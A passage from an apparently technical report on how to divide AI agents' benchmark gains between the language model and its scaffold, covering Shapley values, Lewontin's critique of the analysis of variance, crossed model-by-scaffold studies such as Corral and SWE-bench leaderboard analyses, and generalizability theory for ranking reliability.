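Going from the weak model in the plain loop to the strong model in the pipeline raises the invented score by 45 points. If the developers change the model first, the model adds 40 points and the pipeline adds 5. If they change the pipeline first, the pipeline adds 20 and the model adds 25. The model's share of the gain is therefore 89% in the first case and 56% in the second, even though both use the same four scores.

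The **Shapley value**, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, removes the dependence on order by averaging over all orders. Let *N* be the set of components, and let *v*(*S*) be the score when the components in a subset *S* have their new version and the rest keep their old one. The value of component *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*N*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*N*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

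where the sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to that subset. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two components there are two orders, so each value is a simple average. The model gets (40 + 25) / 2 = 32.5 points and the pipeline gets (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5. The values always add up to the total gain.

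We can also get the same numbers by starting with what each component adds on its own, 40 and 20, and subtracting 7.5 from each, which is half of the −15 interaction. Splitting the interaction equally is a reasonable convention, but the four scores don't show that the model and the pipeline are equally responsible for the overlap.

Shapley values can also be negative or exceed the total gain, so they don't always look like shares. For Liu's four scores, the method assigns 0.1235 to the larger model and −0.0355 to the extra parts, out of a total gain of 0.088, which makes the model's "share" about 140%.

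### The choice of baseline

The 32.5 points come from comparing the strong model with a weak one and the pipeline with a plain loop. Using no model and no scaffold as the baseline instead would show only that both parts are necessary. A model without a scaffold cannot act, and a pipeline without a model cannot get answers to its prompts, so each scores 0 alone. Whichever is added second then gets all 55 points, which gives each a Shapley value of 27.5. Any model and pipeline that score nothing apart would split their joint score evenly in this way, however good or bad either of them is.

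The philosopher Robert Northcott found the same pattern in an argument about plants. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause as

*E*(*C*₁ & *W*) − *E*(*C*₀ & *W*),

the effect *E* with the cause at its actual level *C*₁, minus the effect with the cause at some alternative level *C*₀, while the background conditions *W* stay the same. A plant with no genes has no height, and neither does a plant with no environment. Measured against absence, therefore, genes and environment each have a strength equal to the plant's full height. The tie comes from choosing absence as *C*₀, and other choices break it.

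Removing the model doesn't always reduce the score to zero, either. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) investigates how much of a planning agent's work the scaffold can do before it needs the language model. A Kaggle pipeline could likewise contain a standard classifier that it trains and submits whenever the language model returns nothing usable. If that fallback alone scored 8, the split between the model's share and the pipeline's would change again.

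| The model replaces | The pipeline replaces | Total gain | Model | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weak model | A plain loop | 45 | 32.5 | 12.5 |
| The weak model | No scaffold | 55 | 12.5 | 42.5 |
| No model, scoring 0 in the pipeline | No scaffold | 55 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| No model, scoring 8 in the pipeline | No scaffold | 55 | 23.5 | 31.5 |

All four rows describe the same system, which scores 55. The model's share of the gain is correctly calculated in each row, but it ranges from 23% to 72% because the baselines differ. A percentage is therefore close to meaningless without its baseline. The first row is the most useful for most purposes because someone might actually use either of its two baselines instead of the system.

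### Lewontin's argument

Geneticists had this dispute half a century ago. Some had estimated what percentage of the variation in a human trait was genetic, and readers took the figure as a guide to how much a better environment could change the trait. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Richard Lewontin (1974) argued that the percentage does not show this, and that the method used to estimate it does not separate causes at all.

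Lewontin gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting the bricks each man laid measures his contribution. But if one man only makes mortar while his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the two materials by volume is a meaningless way to divide the credit. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, no one can assign quantities to the causes of a single result. A similar problem arises when a model writes scripts and a pipeline runs them and selects among them.

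Statisticians had a way around the problem, which was to explain differences from the average instead of the result itself. The analysis of variance uses the equation

*Y* − μ = (*G* − μ) + (*E* − μ) + *GE* + *e*.

For agents, *Y* is one system's score and μ is the mean score of all the systems in the sample. *G* is the model's mean over the scaffolds, *E* is the scaffold's mean over the models, *GE* is the interaction between them, and *e* is luck. The variance of each term is then the share due to that cause. Zhang and colleagues propose such a decomposition for benchmark scores, and researchers have begun to measure the shares.

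Lewontin's objection is that *G* and *E* are averages over whatever the sample contains. On a leaderboard with one entry for each of the four invented systems, the model accounts for 83% of the variance, the scaffold for 12% and the interaction for 4%. If nine in ten entries instead use the weak model, with both scaffolds still equally common, the model's share falls to 51% and the scaffold's rises to 46%, even though the four systems and their scores have not changed.

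Two more of his warnings apply to these numbers. The first is that removing one source of variation can increase the total, though people tend to assume it must reduce it. If the organisers of the first leaderboard made everyone use the plain loop, the variance would rise from 317 to 400, because the two models differ most there. The second is against treating causes as independent because the interaction term is small, which people also tend to do. Here the interaction is only 4% of the variance, even though the pipeline helps the weak model four times as much as the strong one.

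Lewontin allows that the analysis of variance describes causes correctly only when their effects simply add, so that a change of environment affects all genotypes by the same amount. Otherwise, he wanted researchers to study what geneticists call the norm of reaction, a record of how each genotype turns out in each environment. The two-by-two table of scores is a small norm of reaction for models.

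Two replies accept much of this and dispute the rest. Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, thinks Lewontin went too far when he called variance shares useless. In his view, they are meaningful as long as people treat them as estimates about a particular population. By this standard, "the model explains 83% of the variance among these four systems" is a sound claim, but it becomes wrong if someone drops the last four words.

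Northcott agrees that the analysis of variance is a poor guide to action, but argues that the credit for a single result can be divided once the alternatives are chosen. In his fictional farm data, the analysis of variance rates fertilizer a far stronger influence on plant height than breed. Suppose a farmer with a fixed budget can afford either a large improvement in fertilizer, which adds 7.5 units of height, or a small improvement in breed, which adds 2.5. She should buy the fertilizer. If the choice is instead between a small improvement in fertilizer, which adds 3 units, and a complete change of breed, which adds 5, she should buy the new breed. The analysis of variance would have misled her in the second case. A team with money for either a better model or a better pipeline likewise needs to know the effect of each available change, not a general ranking of models against scaffolds.

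Lewontin's point about samples applies fully to AI agents, and is perhaps more serious for them. Even in genetics, as *Diversity and its causes* explains in discussing his paper, it is unclear which mix of genotypes and environments an analysis should use. It could be a uniform one, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history produced. Scaffolds have no natural population, since anyone can write new ones at any time. Leaderboard entries also don't pair models with scaffolds at random. Lewontin warned that some genotypes may end up in particular environments more often than others, and model developers deliberately create the same kind of pattern when they tune a scaffold to their own model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that scores from such private scaffolds consistently beat the best open-source results.

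Lewontin's pessimism about measurement applies much less to AI agents. He thought norms of reaction for complex human traits were impossible to obtain because nobody can test the same genotype in a variety of environments, but anyone with access to a model can run it in a dozen scaffolds from the same starting state. For AI agents, his argument is therefore a reason to distrust a percentage alone and to publish the table of scores.

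### Shapley values for the parts of an agent

Two studies have computed Shapley values for agent components by testing every combination. They define a component differently, so their numbers answer different questions.

Liu kept the model fixed and switched five parts of the scaffold on and off: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each part was a block of text in the prompt. The main experiment ran the smaller Llama model through all 2⁵ = 32 combinations on 100 HotpotQA questions and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with at most four reasoning steps per question.

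| Part of the scaffold | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Planning has a negative value on both tasks. On HotpotQA its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.055 to −0.003, so the result is unlikely to be chance, though it is close to zero. The value is an average, and adding the planning block lowered the score in seven of the eight combinations that already had tools but raised it in the other.

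The block told the model to work out, before each action, what information it still needed and how best to find it. Liu measured the effect of that instruction on a small model limited to four steps. The model could still plan without the instruction, so the result does not show that planning is bad for agents. Planning might help much more in a research project that lasts a day, and Liu lists the short step limit among the study's limitations.

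Some of the +0.177 value for tool use is credit for being able to answer at all, as Liu acknowledges. This problem is to be expected from the choice of baseline. The tool block also contained the command for submitting an answer, so the model had no proper way to submit one without it. HotpotQA scores averaged 0.204 in the combinations with tools and 0.043 in those without. Liu also reports that tool use accounts for 70% of the scaffold's value, a share calculated from the sum of the five parts' absolute values. Tool use would account for 109% of the actual gain from adding all five parts, which was about 0.163.

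In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept the scaffold fixed and changed the model inside it. Their agent has four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and each module calls a language model. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, initially runs all four. The researchers then replaced it with a stronger or weaker test model in every combination of modules, from none to all four (2⁴ = 16 combinations). They tested nine models this way on more than 1,500 tasks, from online shopping to theorem proving. The values for the four modules add up to the gain from replacing the model everywhere, so they show how much a better model improves a given pipeline and how much of that gain comes from each job.

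| Test model and task | Success rate, Llama in all modules → test model in all | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mathematics | 18.0% → 83.4% | +0.038 | +0.131 | +0.442 | +0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, operating a computer | 1.0% → 60.8% | +0.078 | +0.458 | +0.071 | −0.008 |
| GLM-4-air, ordering tickets | 19.9% → 15.0% | −0.195 | +0.172 | −0.020 | −0.006 |

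The same model's gain comes mostly through action on one task and through reasoning on another, so the ranking of the modules depends on the task as well as the model. The third row has a much larger negative value for planning than Liu's, meaning that GLM-4-air did worse than the small Llama model as a planner, by 19.5 percentage points on average, though it did better as a reasoner. Comparing only the two complete systems would have shown a loss of five points and hidden both effects.

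Yang and colleagues also tested how much their choice of baseline mattered by repeating the robot cooperation task with GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Llama as the default model. The values necessarily changed, but the researchers cared more about whether each pair of test models kept its order. The order held in 92% of pairs for reasoning, 86% for action, 72% for planning and 58% for reflection, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They report an overall consistency of 85%, although the mean of the four figures is 77%. Rankings were least stable for planning and reflection, the modules closest to integration.

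A newer paper, *CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026), applies the method to training. It compares agents before and after reinforcement learning, which trains them by rewarding good outcomes. The agents answer questions by searching. The trained and untrained versions of each agent share a single run, and each version writes only the parts assigned to it: the reasoning, the decision whether to search again or answer, the search queries, or the final answer. For one small Llama model, accuracy rose by 16.1 points, and the reasoning share of that gain was −23%. *CO-GRAFT* reports no shares when the total gain is below four points, because dividing by a number near zero makes the percentages unstable.

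Two of their checks bear on any claim about a model's share. When they replaced strict matching of answers with more lenient scoring, the final answer's share of one model's gain fell from 38% to −5%. Most of the credit had been for writing answers in the expected format, so the share depends on the scoring rule as well as the baseline. They also replaced the trained model's decision about when to stop searching with a fixed rule, such as "search once". The best fixed rule came within one point of the trained agent. The decision had earned credit in the Shapley calculation even though one line of code could replace what the model had learned about when to stop.

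None of these studies tested a system that does research, and extending the method to one would take a lot of computing time. Each of the seven decisions in the audit could be made by the pipeline's rule or by the model's own judgement, so calculating a Shapley value for each decision would require testing 2⁷ = 128 versions of the scaffold. MLE-bench recommends at least 225 attempts per version, so the experiment would need at least 28,800 attempts of up to 24 hours each for a single model.

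## Running the same models in several scaffolds

A **crossed comparison** is an experiment that runs each of several models in each of several scaffolds on the same tasks. Readers can use the resulting table of scores to make the comparison that suits their decision. Researchers have also used such tables to study whether models or scaffolds matter more in general, but three analyses from 2026 reached different conclusions. In one, the scaffold made almost no difference. In another, scaffolds mattered more than models, and in the third, the two mattered about equally.

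### Setting up the comparison

To measure what a fixed workflow contributes, the experiment first needs at least one scaffold with the workflow and one plain agent loop. Comparing two plain loops can't show the workflow's effect, however many models run in them. The remaining steps keep everything else equal.

1. Record the exact version and reasoning setting of each model, and the code version of each scaffold.
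2. Draw one set of tasks and use it in every cell. A cell is one model in one scaffold.
3. Give every cell the same tools, data and network access, unless the tools are the feature under test.
4. Set the same budget for every cell, and log what each run actually uses.
5. Run every cell several times with the same list of seeds. A seed is the starting value for a program's random choices, such as how it splits a dataset.
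6. Grade all outputs with the same code, and decide beforehand whether a crash or timeout counts as a failure.
7. Publish the score of every cell as well as the averages.

Giving each scaffold the same tools takes some care, because scaffolds often come with their own. If a research pipeline includes a literature search and the plain loop has none, the comparison measures the effect of access to papers along with that of the workflow. A scaffold can also contain information about the answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that one of the scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, loads worked examples that overlap with the test set.

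Whether two budgets are equal depends on whether they are counted in steps, tool calls or tokens. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on three software benchmarks in two scaffolds: the minimal mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full coding product. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of problems to repair in real software projects, every run had the same limit of 250 steps. In mini-SWE-agent, the model Qwen3.7-Max averaged 42 tool calls and 0.77 million tokens of prompt text per task. In OpenCode, it took slightly fewer steps but averaged 72 tool calls and 1.52 million prompt tokens.

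Comparing scaffolds requires repeated runs even at temperature 0, where a model picks its most probable next word. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports results for three models in τ-bench's four scaffolds at that setting, with 15 tasks for each pairing of model and scaffold. Changing the scaffold changed a model's score by up to four tasks, but rerunning one pairing unchanged also raised its score from 11 solved tasks to 13.

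If every model runs in every scaffold the same number of times, analysis of variance splits the total variation exactly into parts for models, scaffolds, their interaction and repeat runs. When some combinations are missing, the model and scaffold parts can overlap, and the analyst has to decide which one to count the overlap toward.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) applies this design to medical tasks. It defines the scaffold's share as the scaffold part plus the interaction, divided by the total. It would be just as reasonable to define the model's share the same way, but the interaction would then be counted in both shares. A published share therefore needs to be reported with its formula.

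The main obstacle is cost. Three models in two scaffolds would take at least 1,350 attempts on MLE-bench.

### Corral: three models in two plain loops

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found that the scaffold made almost no difference. They built a test framework called Corral and made more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Some domains mainly require carrying out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while others require investigation. In one of the latter, the agent must identify unknown ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents, with a limited volume of sample to use.

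Corral treats tools as part of the task environment, so both scaffolds call the same functions. Each task has a fixed limit of between 20 and 40 model calls. In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its tool request as one stream of text. The second uses structured tool calling, in which the model provider's software extracts the tool's name and arguments. Both are plain agent loops. Ríos-García and colleagues deliberately left out plan-then-execute pipelines and other elaborate designs, so the study did not test a fixed research workflow.

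Their headline figure comes from a two-stage calculation. In the first stage, the three models answered test questions about each domain, some on knowledge and some on reasoning. A standard formula from educational testing turned the answers into abilities:

P(correct) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

Here θ is the model's ability in that domain, *b* is the difficulty of the question, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The second stage predicts success on the actual tasks from these abilities:

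log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + *kK* + *rR* + scaffold + other terms.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, where *p* is the probability of success. *K* and *R* are the model's estimated knowledge and reasoning ability, and their slopes, *k* and *r*, may differ for each combination of domain and difficulty. The other terms cover the setting, the individual task and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, domain and difficulty for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

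The abstract attributes the 41.4% to "the base model", but the figure is for estimated reasoning ability alone. An appendix gives 45.2% for knowledge and reasoning together, with a 90% interval from 41.4% to 48.8%. This is the better figure to quote for the model, because the calculation has little power to isolate the effect of reasoning. Each combination of domain and difficulty contains only three models, and the formula has three adjustable numbers (an intercept and two slopes). It can therefore match the three models' averages almost regardless of what *K* and *R* measure, constrained only by statistical assumptions that pull the slopes towards a common value. The result is good evidence that the three models differed a great deal, but much weaker evidence that reasoning was the cause.

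### The missing interaction

Ríos-García and colleagues compared eight versions of the second-stage formula. Some let the scaffold's effect vary by domain or difficulty, but none let it vary by model, so the 1.5% can't include the interaction between model and scaffold, which is large in the published scores. The table gives the mean over the study's 17 combinations of domain and difficulty, weighted equally.

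| Mean score | ReAct | Structured tool calling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.49 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.04 | 0.32 | +0.28 |

Structured tool calling made little difference to two of the models and raised the third's score by 28 points. GPT-4o scored well above GPT-OSS-120B in ReAct but well below it in structured tool calling. The difference between scaffolds was greatest on a task in which the agent places a molecule on a model of a catalyst's surface, where GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.00 in one scaffold and 1.00 in the other.

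The models account for 77% of the variation among these six averages, the scaffolds for 5% and the interaction for 18%. The scaffold's share would be 23% by the definition in *MedicalHarness*. These percentages are higher than Corral's partly because averaging removes the differences between tasks. Some of the 17 averages also depend on very few runs.

Formatting errors probably explain much of the interaction. GPT-OSS-120B produced malformed responses in 41% of its runs, compared with 6.2% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Typical faults were missing closing tags in ReAct and invalid tool arguments. The researchers added no code to repair or retry such responses because they wanted to test every model in the same minimal scaffold. A repair step might have closed most of the gap and further reduced the scaffold's measured share. GPT-OSS-120B's ReAct score is therefore not a reliable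 measure of how well it reasons about chemistry.

### Run records and borrowed steps

Corral's end-to-end scores can't show how an agent connected its steps, so Ríos-García and colleagues also examined the run records. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in ReAct runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on, and mark which earlier steps each one used. On a sample of 25 records, its labels agreed with human labels 95.7% of the time.

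In 68% of the records, an agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 53% it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and in 26% it revised a belief because a test had contradicted it. One run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a failure to integrate evidence. The model had to identify a molecule from its spectra, and it requested a list of candidate structures and received 20, including the correct one. It then guessed structures one at a time without going back to the list.

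The exact rates are uncertain. An appendix to the same paper lists the rate of unused evidence as 88% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and the rate of revision after a contradiction as 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o. Both sets of figures support the conclusion that the agents often ignored evidence.

Ríos-García and colleagues took all the labelled records from ReAct because those contain explicit reasoning, so these results don't show that the scaffold is irrelevant to this behaviour. Two experts separately annotated 773 records from both scaffolds by hand, and their counts suggest that the scaffold affects how a model works. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 240 planning statements in ReAct and 34 in structured tool calling, while GPT-4o made 33 in ReAct and 61 in structured tool calling. These are raw totals, but the two scaffolds had similar numbers of unremarkable steps.

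In another experiment, the researchers had agents continue from partway through earlier runs. They collected records of successful and failed runs on tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time, then began each new run by replaying part of a record. They replayed either the first one or two steps or everything except the last one or two. The program executed each replayed tool call again, so the agent started from a consistent state.

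On the machine learning task, which was to build a model that predicts properties of materials, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate above the baseline. Early steps did not help with identifying molecules, identifying ions or planning chemical syntheses. Only nearly complete runs helped on those tasks, and they may already contain most of the answer. The final steps of a failed run reduced the success rate to 12% or less in identifying molecules and ions, but it stayed at 40% or more on the machine learning task.

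Ríos-García and colleagues call this an extreme form of scaffolding and conclude that scaffold engineering alone can't fix the reasoning failures. The experiment shows that a good start was not enough for these models in the harder domains. But a fixed workflow can force a step to happen without supplying its content, for example by refusing an answer until the agent has tested its hypothesis. The experiments with the two loops and the borrowed steps didn't test that kind of rule.

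### Scaffolds ahead of models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite ranking. They used existing results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for 18 models on benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and other areas. Most of the benchmarks have results from both a general-purpose scaffold and one made for that benchmark.

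The calculation has three steps.

1. Convert each score to log-odds and regress it on the logarithm of the price and on the benchmark. This gives an adjusted R² of 0.519, which means that price and benchmark explain about half of the variation, after a correction for the number of variables.
2. Add a variable for each model and note how far the adjusted R² rises.
3. Remove the model variables, add one for each scaffold instead, and note the rise again.

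The rise was larger for scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues also added the two sets of variables one at a time, and the order made little difference.

The regression adds benchmarks first because most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so a scaffold could otherwise seem good merely because its benchmark is easy. But the comparison still favours scaffolds over models. A specialist scaffold's variable measures how far it beats the general scaffold on its own benchmark, so the regression in effect estimates a separate scaffold effect for each benchmark, but only one effect per model across all of them. If a model is strong at coding and weak at browsing, its variable captures only the average, and the rest of the difference counts as unexplained.

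Controlling for price also changes the question. Suppose model A scores 60 at $10 a task and model B scores 40 at $1, whichever scaffold they run in, and that across the whole sample, paying ten times as much is associated with 20 more points. The regression then attributes A's entire lead to price and none of it to the model. That is reasonable for a buyer who wants the best score for a fixed sum, but it is the wrong control for measuring how much more A can do. Gundlach and colleagues correctly describe their finding as one about price-performance, but a reader could easily mistake it for one about performance alone.

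The results for single benchmarks rest on fewer assumptions. In the strongest cases, moving from the general scaffold to a specialist one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, the specialist scaffold made every model both cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others. Two random models had only a 58% chance of ranking in the same order under both scaffolds, where 50% would mean the two rankings were unrelated.

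Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results. Those runs used only Claude models, so they don't show how well the scaffold would work with a competitor's model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have tuned the scaffold and the models to each other, but say they can't tell from their data. They present the whole analysis as a first pass, with one general scaffold as the baseline. A weaker baseline would have made the specialist scaffolds look even better.

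### Matching entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard

A third approach is to search a public leaderboard for entries that share a model or a scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Only 61 of the leaderboard's 134 entries name a single usable model, and they cover 55 of the 1,020 possible pairings of 34 scaffolds with 30 models.

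| SWE-bench Verified | Median range between best and worst | Largest range reported |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different scaffolds | 15.6 points | 29.8 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nine scaffolds) |
| Same scaffold, different models | 12.0 points | not given |
| Same model and scaffold, repeat entries | 5.4 points | 23.2 points |

At face value, the ranges suggest that the scaffold matters at least as much as the model and that both matter more than chance, but the rows may differ partly because some contain larger groups. A range tends to grow with the number of entries. If scores come from the same bell curve, the range of nine entries is on average 2.6 times the range of two. The last row also mixes chance with development work, because developers submitted the repeat entries at different dates and may have changed the scaffold in between. For example, three entries that combine the epam-ai-run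 scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 problems.

Liu and colleagues then tried to separate the two factors with an additive formula:

score = overall mean + scaffold effect + model effect.

The formula fitted almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.989, on a part of the table where entries are linked by shared models and scaffolds. The estimated effects spanned 37.6 points for scaffolds and 47.9 for models, which is the basis for treating the two as comparable in size.

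The high R² partly reflects how many parameters the formula has for so few scores. It fits 20 scores from ten scaffolds and seven models using 16 parameters (one mean, nine free scaffold effects and six free model effects). That leaves only four degrees of freedom for detecting an interaction, compared with 54 in a complete table of all 70 combinations. Even random numbers would give this formula an average R² of about 0.79. Adjusting the reported R² for the number of parameters lowers it to about 0.95. The 20 known scores are therefore close to additive relative to their large overall spread, but nobody knows whether the 50 missing scores would be. Liu and colleagues warn that the fitted ranges are neither causal effects nor shares of variance.

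They also tested for interactions directly wherever two scaffolds had each been run with the same two models. Six of the nine comparisons showed a statistically significant interaction after correction for multiple tests. In one, epam-ai-run beat another scaffold, SWE-agent, by 95 problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 51 with Claude 4 Sonnet, an interaction of 44. In another, the ranking of epam-ai-run and Agentless reversed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

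These tests measure how much the result depends on the choice of problems, but not how much it would change if the developers ran or submitted the system again. In the first example, the lead of 95 uses the average of the three epam-ai-run entries. The lead would be 30 and the interaction −21 with only the earliest entry, and 146 and +95 with only the latest. Five of the nine interactions were still significant when the best entry was used in every cell, so the leaderboard probably has some real interaction, though its size in any one square is much less certain.

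### Why the answers differ

The analyses sampled different things and measured them differently.

| | Corral | Holistic Agent Leaderboard | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 18 | 30 |
| Scaffolds | 2 similar loops | One general scaffold, several specialist ones | 34, of many designs |
| Every model in every scaffold | Yes | No | No |
| Measure | Log-odds of success | Log-odds of success, at a given price | Problems solved |
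| Larger effect | Model | Scaffold | About level |

The measured contributions of model and scaffold probably depend most on the range of models and scaffolds tested. Switching between two loops that differ mainly in how the model writes its requests can change the results only a little, while switching to a scaffold built for a particular benchmark can change them much more. The choice of models affects the measured contributions just as strongly, as shown by recalculating the Corral averages with one model left out at a time.

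| Models kept from Corral | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 77% | 5% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o | 99% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B | 73% | 10% | 17% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B | 3% | 42% | 55% |

If the researchers had left out Claude Sonnet 4.5, they would have found that the model hardly matters. Their scores illustrate Lewontin's objection to apportioning causes, which is that the share assigned to each cause depends on which cases are included.

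Whether stronger models gain more or less from a complex scaffold can depend on the tasks. Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent on 300 SWE-bench Pro problems shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With the strongest DeepSeek model, the advantage was 0.6 points, or two problems. On ProgramBench, where the agent writes a whole program from scratch, only the newest models consistently gained from OpenCode. On all 200 ProgramBench tasks, the strongest Qwen model scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent and 51.7 in OpenCode. Hu and colleagues suggest that a complex scaffold compensates for a model's weakness on familiar repair work and amplifies its strength on open-ended work. This fits their data, which cover only two scaffolds and two model families. Research projects are more like the open-ended tasks, so it would be risky to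 assume that better models will make research scaffolds unnecessary.

The analyses also differ in their controls. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard analysis removes any part of a model's lead that correlates with its price, and Corral's does not. The total behind Corral's percentages also includes differences between domains and tasks, which makes the model's and the scaffold's shares smaller than in a split of averages. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) is an extreme case of this. It analyses 60,112 outcomes, each scored as safe or unsafe, from six models, four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks. The benchmark accounts for 15.1% of the variance and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.5%. Single yes-or-no outcomes vary so much that most causes explain only a small share of the variance, even one that would clearly shift an average. The scaffold's interaction with the benchmark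 was also about three times its main effect, so its influence depended on the benchmark.

The scale of measurement can create or remove an interaction. Suppose a scaffold raises one model from 50% to 60% and another from 90% to 93.1%. In percentage points, the first model gains more than three times as much. In log-odds, both gain 0.41, so there is no interaction. The log-odds scale gives more weight to changes near the top, where a step from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. Gundlach and colleagues prefer it because late gains on a benchmark may reflect larger improvements in ability. A user who cares about the number of solved tasks has good reason to prefer percentage points.

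### What a variance share can be quoted for

A variance share describes the sample it came from, as Freese argued, so Corral's shares support the claim that the averages of its three models differed far more than the averages of its two loops. Shares can also help in planning the next experiment. If repeat runs account for much of the variation, the experiment needs more of them, and if the interaction between model and scaffold is large, a ranking from a single scaffold may not hold in others. A large scaffold share is less of a problem for rankings because, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out, a shift that affects all models equally cancels when they run under the same conditions.

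The share can't be read as a fraction of one system's score or applied to scaffolds outside the sample. Corral's 1.5% can't be used to estimate how much The AI Scientist's four stages contribute, because neither of Corral's loops has stages. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard result doesn't show that a research pipeline would help a model that already runs in a good general scaffold. For a claim about a fixed workflow, the number to quote is the score difference between that workflow and a plain agent loop, for a named model on named tasks, along with the budget and the spread over repeat runs.

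## How many scaffolds a claim about the model needs

A crossed comparison covers only the scaffolds it tests, but people often conclude from it that one model is better than another in scaffolds of that general kind, including untested ones. Whether two scaffolds are enough to support that conclusion depends on how much the models' ranking changes from one scaffold to the next.

### Generalizability theory

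Examiners who mark essays have the same problem. A pupil can get a high mark because she writes well, because the essay question was easy or because the examiner was lenient. The question may also suit her, or the examiner may like her style. **Generalizability theory** is a statistical method for separating these influences and predicting how consistent the scores would be with other questions and examiners.

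Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, calls each set of similar conditions, such as the examiners, a facet. A generalizability study first estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from the pupils, each facet and each interaction. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict the reliability of a test with any number of questions and examiners.

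For agents, models take the place of pupils, tasks the place of essay questions and scaffolds the place of examiners. *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, by Michael Hardy and colleagues, has a formula for the reliability *R* of a model ranking when every model attempts the same *t* tasks in the same *s* scaffolds. Writing V for variance, it is

*R* = V(model) / [ V(model) + V(model × task)/*t* + V(model × scaffold)/*s* + V(rest)/(*t* × *s*) ].

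- **V(model)** is how much the models differ in their average performance over all tasks and scaffolds of the kind sampled. This is the signal.
- **V(model × task)** is how much the models differ in which tasks suit them. More tasks reduce its influence.
- **V(model × scaffold)** is how much the models differ in which scaffolds suit them. Only more scaffolds reduce its influence.
- **V(rest)** is everything else, including luck in a single run. More tasks and more scaffolds both reduce its influence.

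Hardy and colleagues analyse whether each task was solved, so the variances are on the log-odds scale and V(rest) has the standard value π²/3, about 3.29. If V(model) = 1, a model one standard deviation above average solves 73% of the tasks that the average model has a 50% chance of solving.

*R* runs from 0 to 1. If the effects follow bell curves, an experiment with an *R* of 0.5 ranks 75% of pairs of models correctly, and one with an *R* of 0.8 ranks 85% correctly. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applies the same theory to benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers, and treats 0.8 as the conventional threshold.

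### Scaffolds that help every model equally

The formula has no term for a scaffold's average benefit. Suppose model A solves 40% of tasks in a plain agent loop and model B solves 50%. If a pipeline adds 15 points to both, B still leads by 10. If it adds 20 points to A and 5 to B, A leads 60% to 55%. Only an uneven benefit can change the order, so only the interaction between model and scaffold counts as error in a ranking.

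A scaffold that helps every model equally still changes their scores. With the extra 15 points, B rises from 50% to 65%, which matters to anyone who has set a limit at 60%. Calculating the reliability of the score itself therefore requires adding the scaffold and task variances to the error. In Brennan's example of a writing test with three questions and two examiners, reliability is 0.74 for ranking the pupils and 0.68 for their actual marks. The gap is much larger for agents. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks they examined, and that on several the reliability of the scores stayed near zero however many tasks they assumed.

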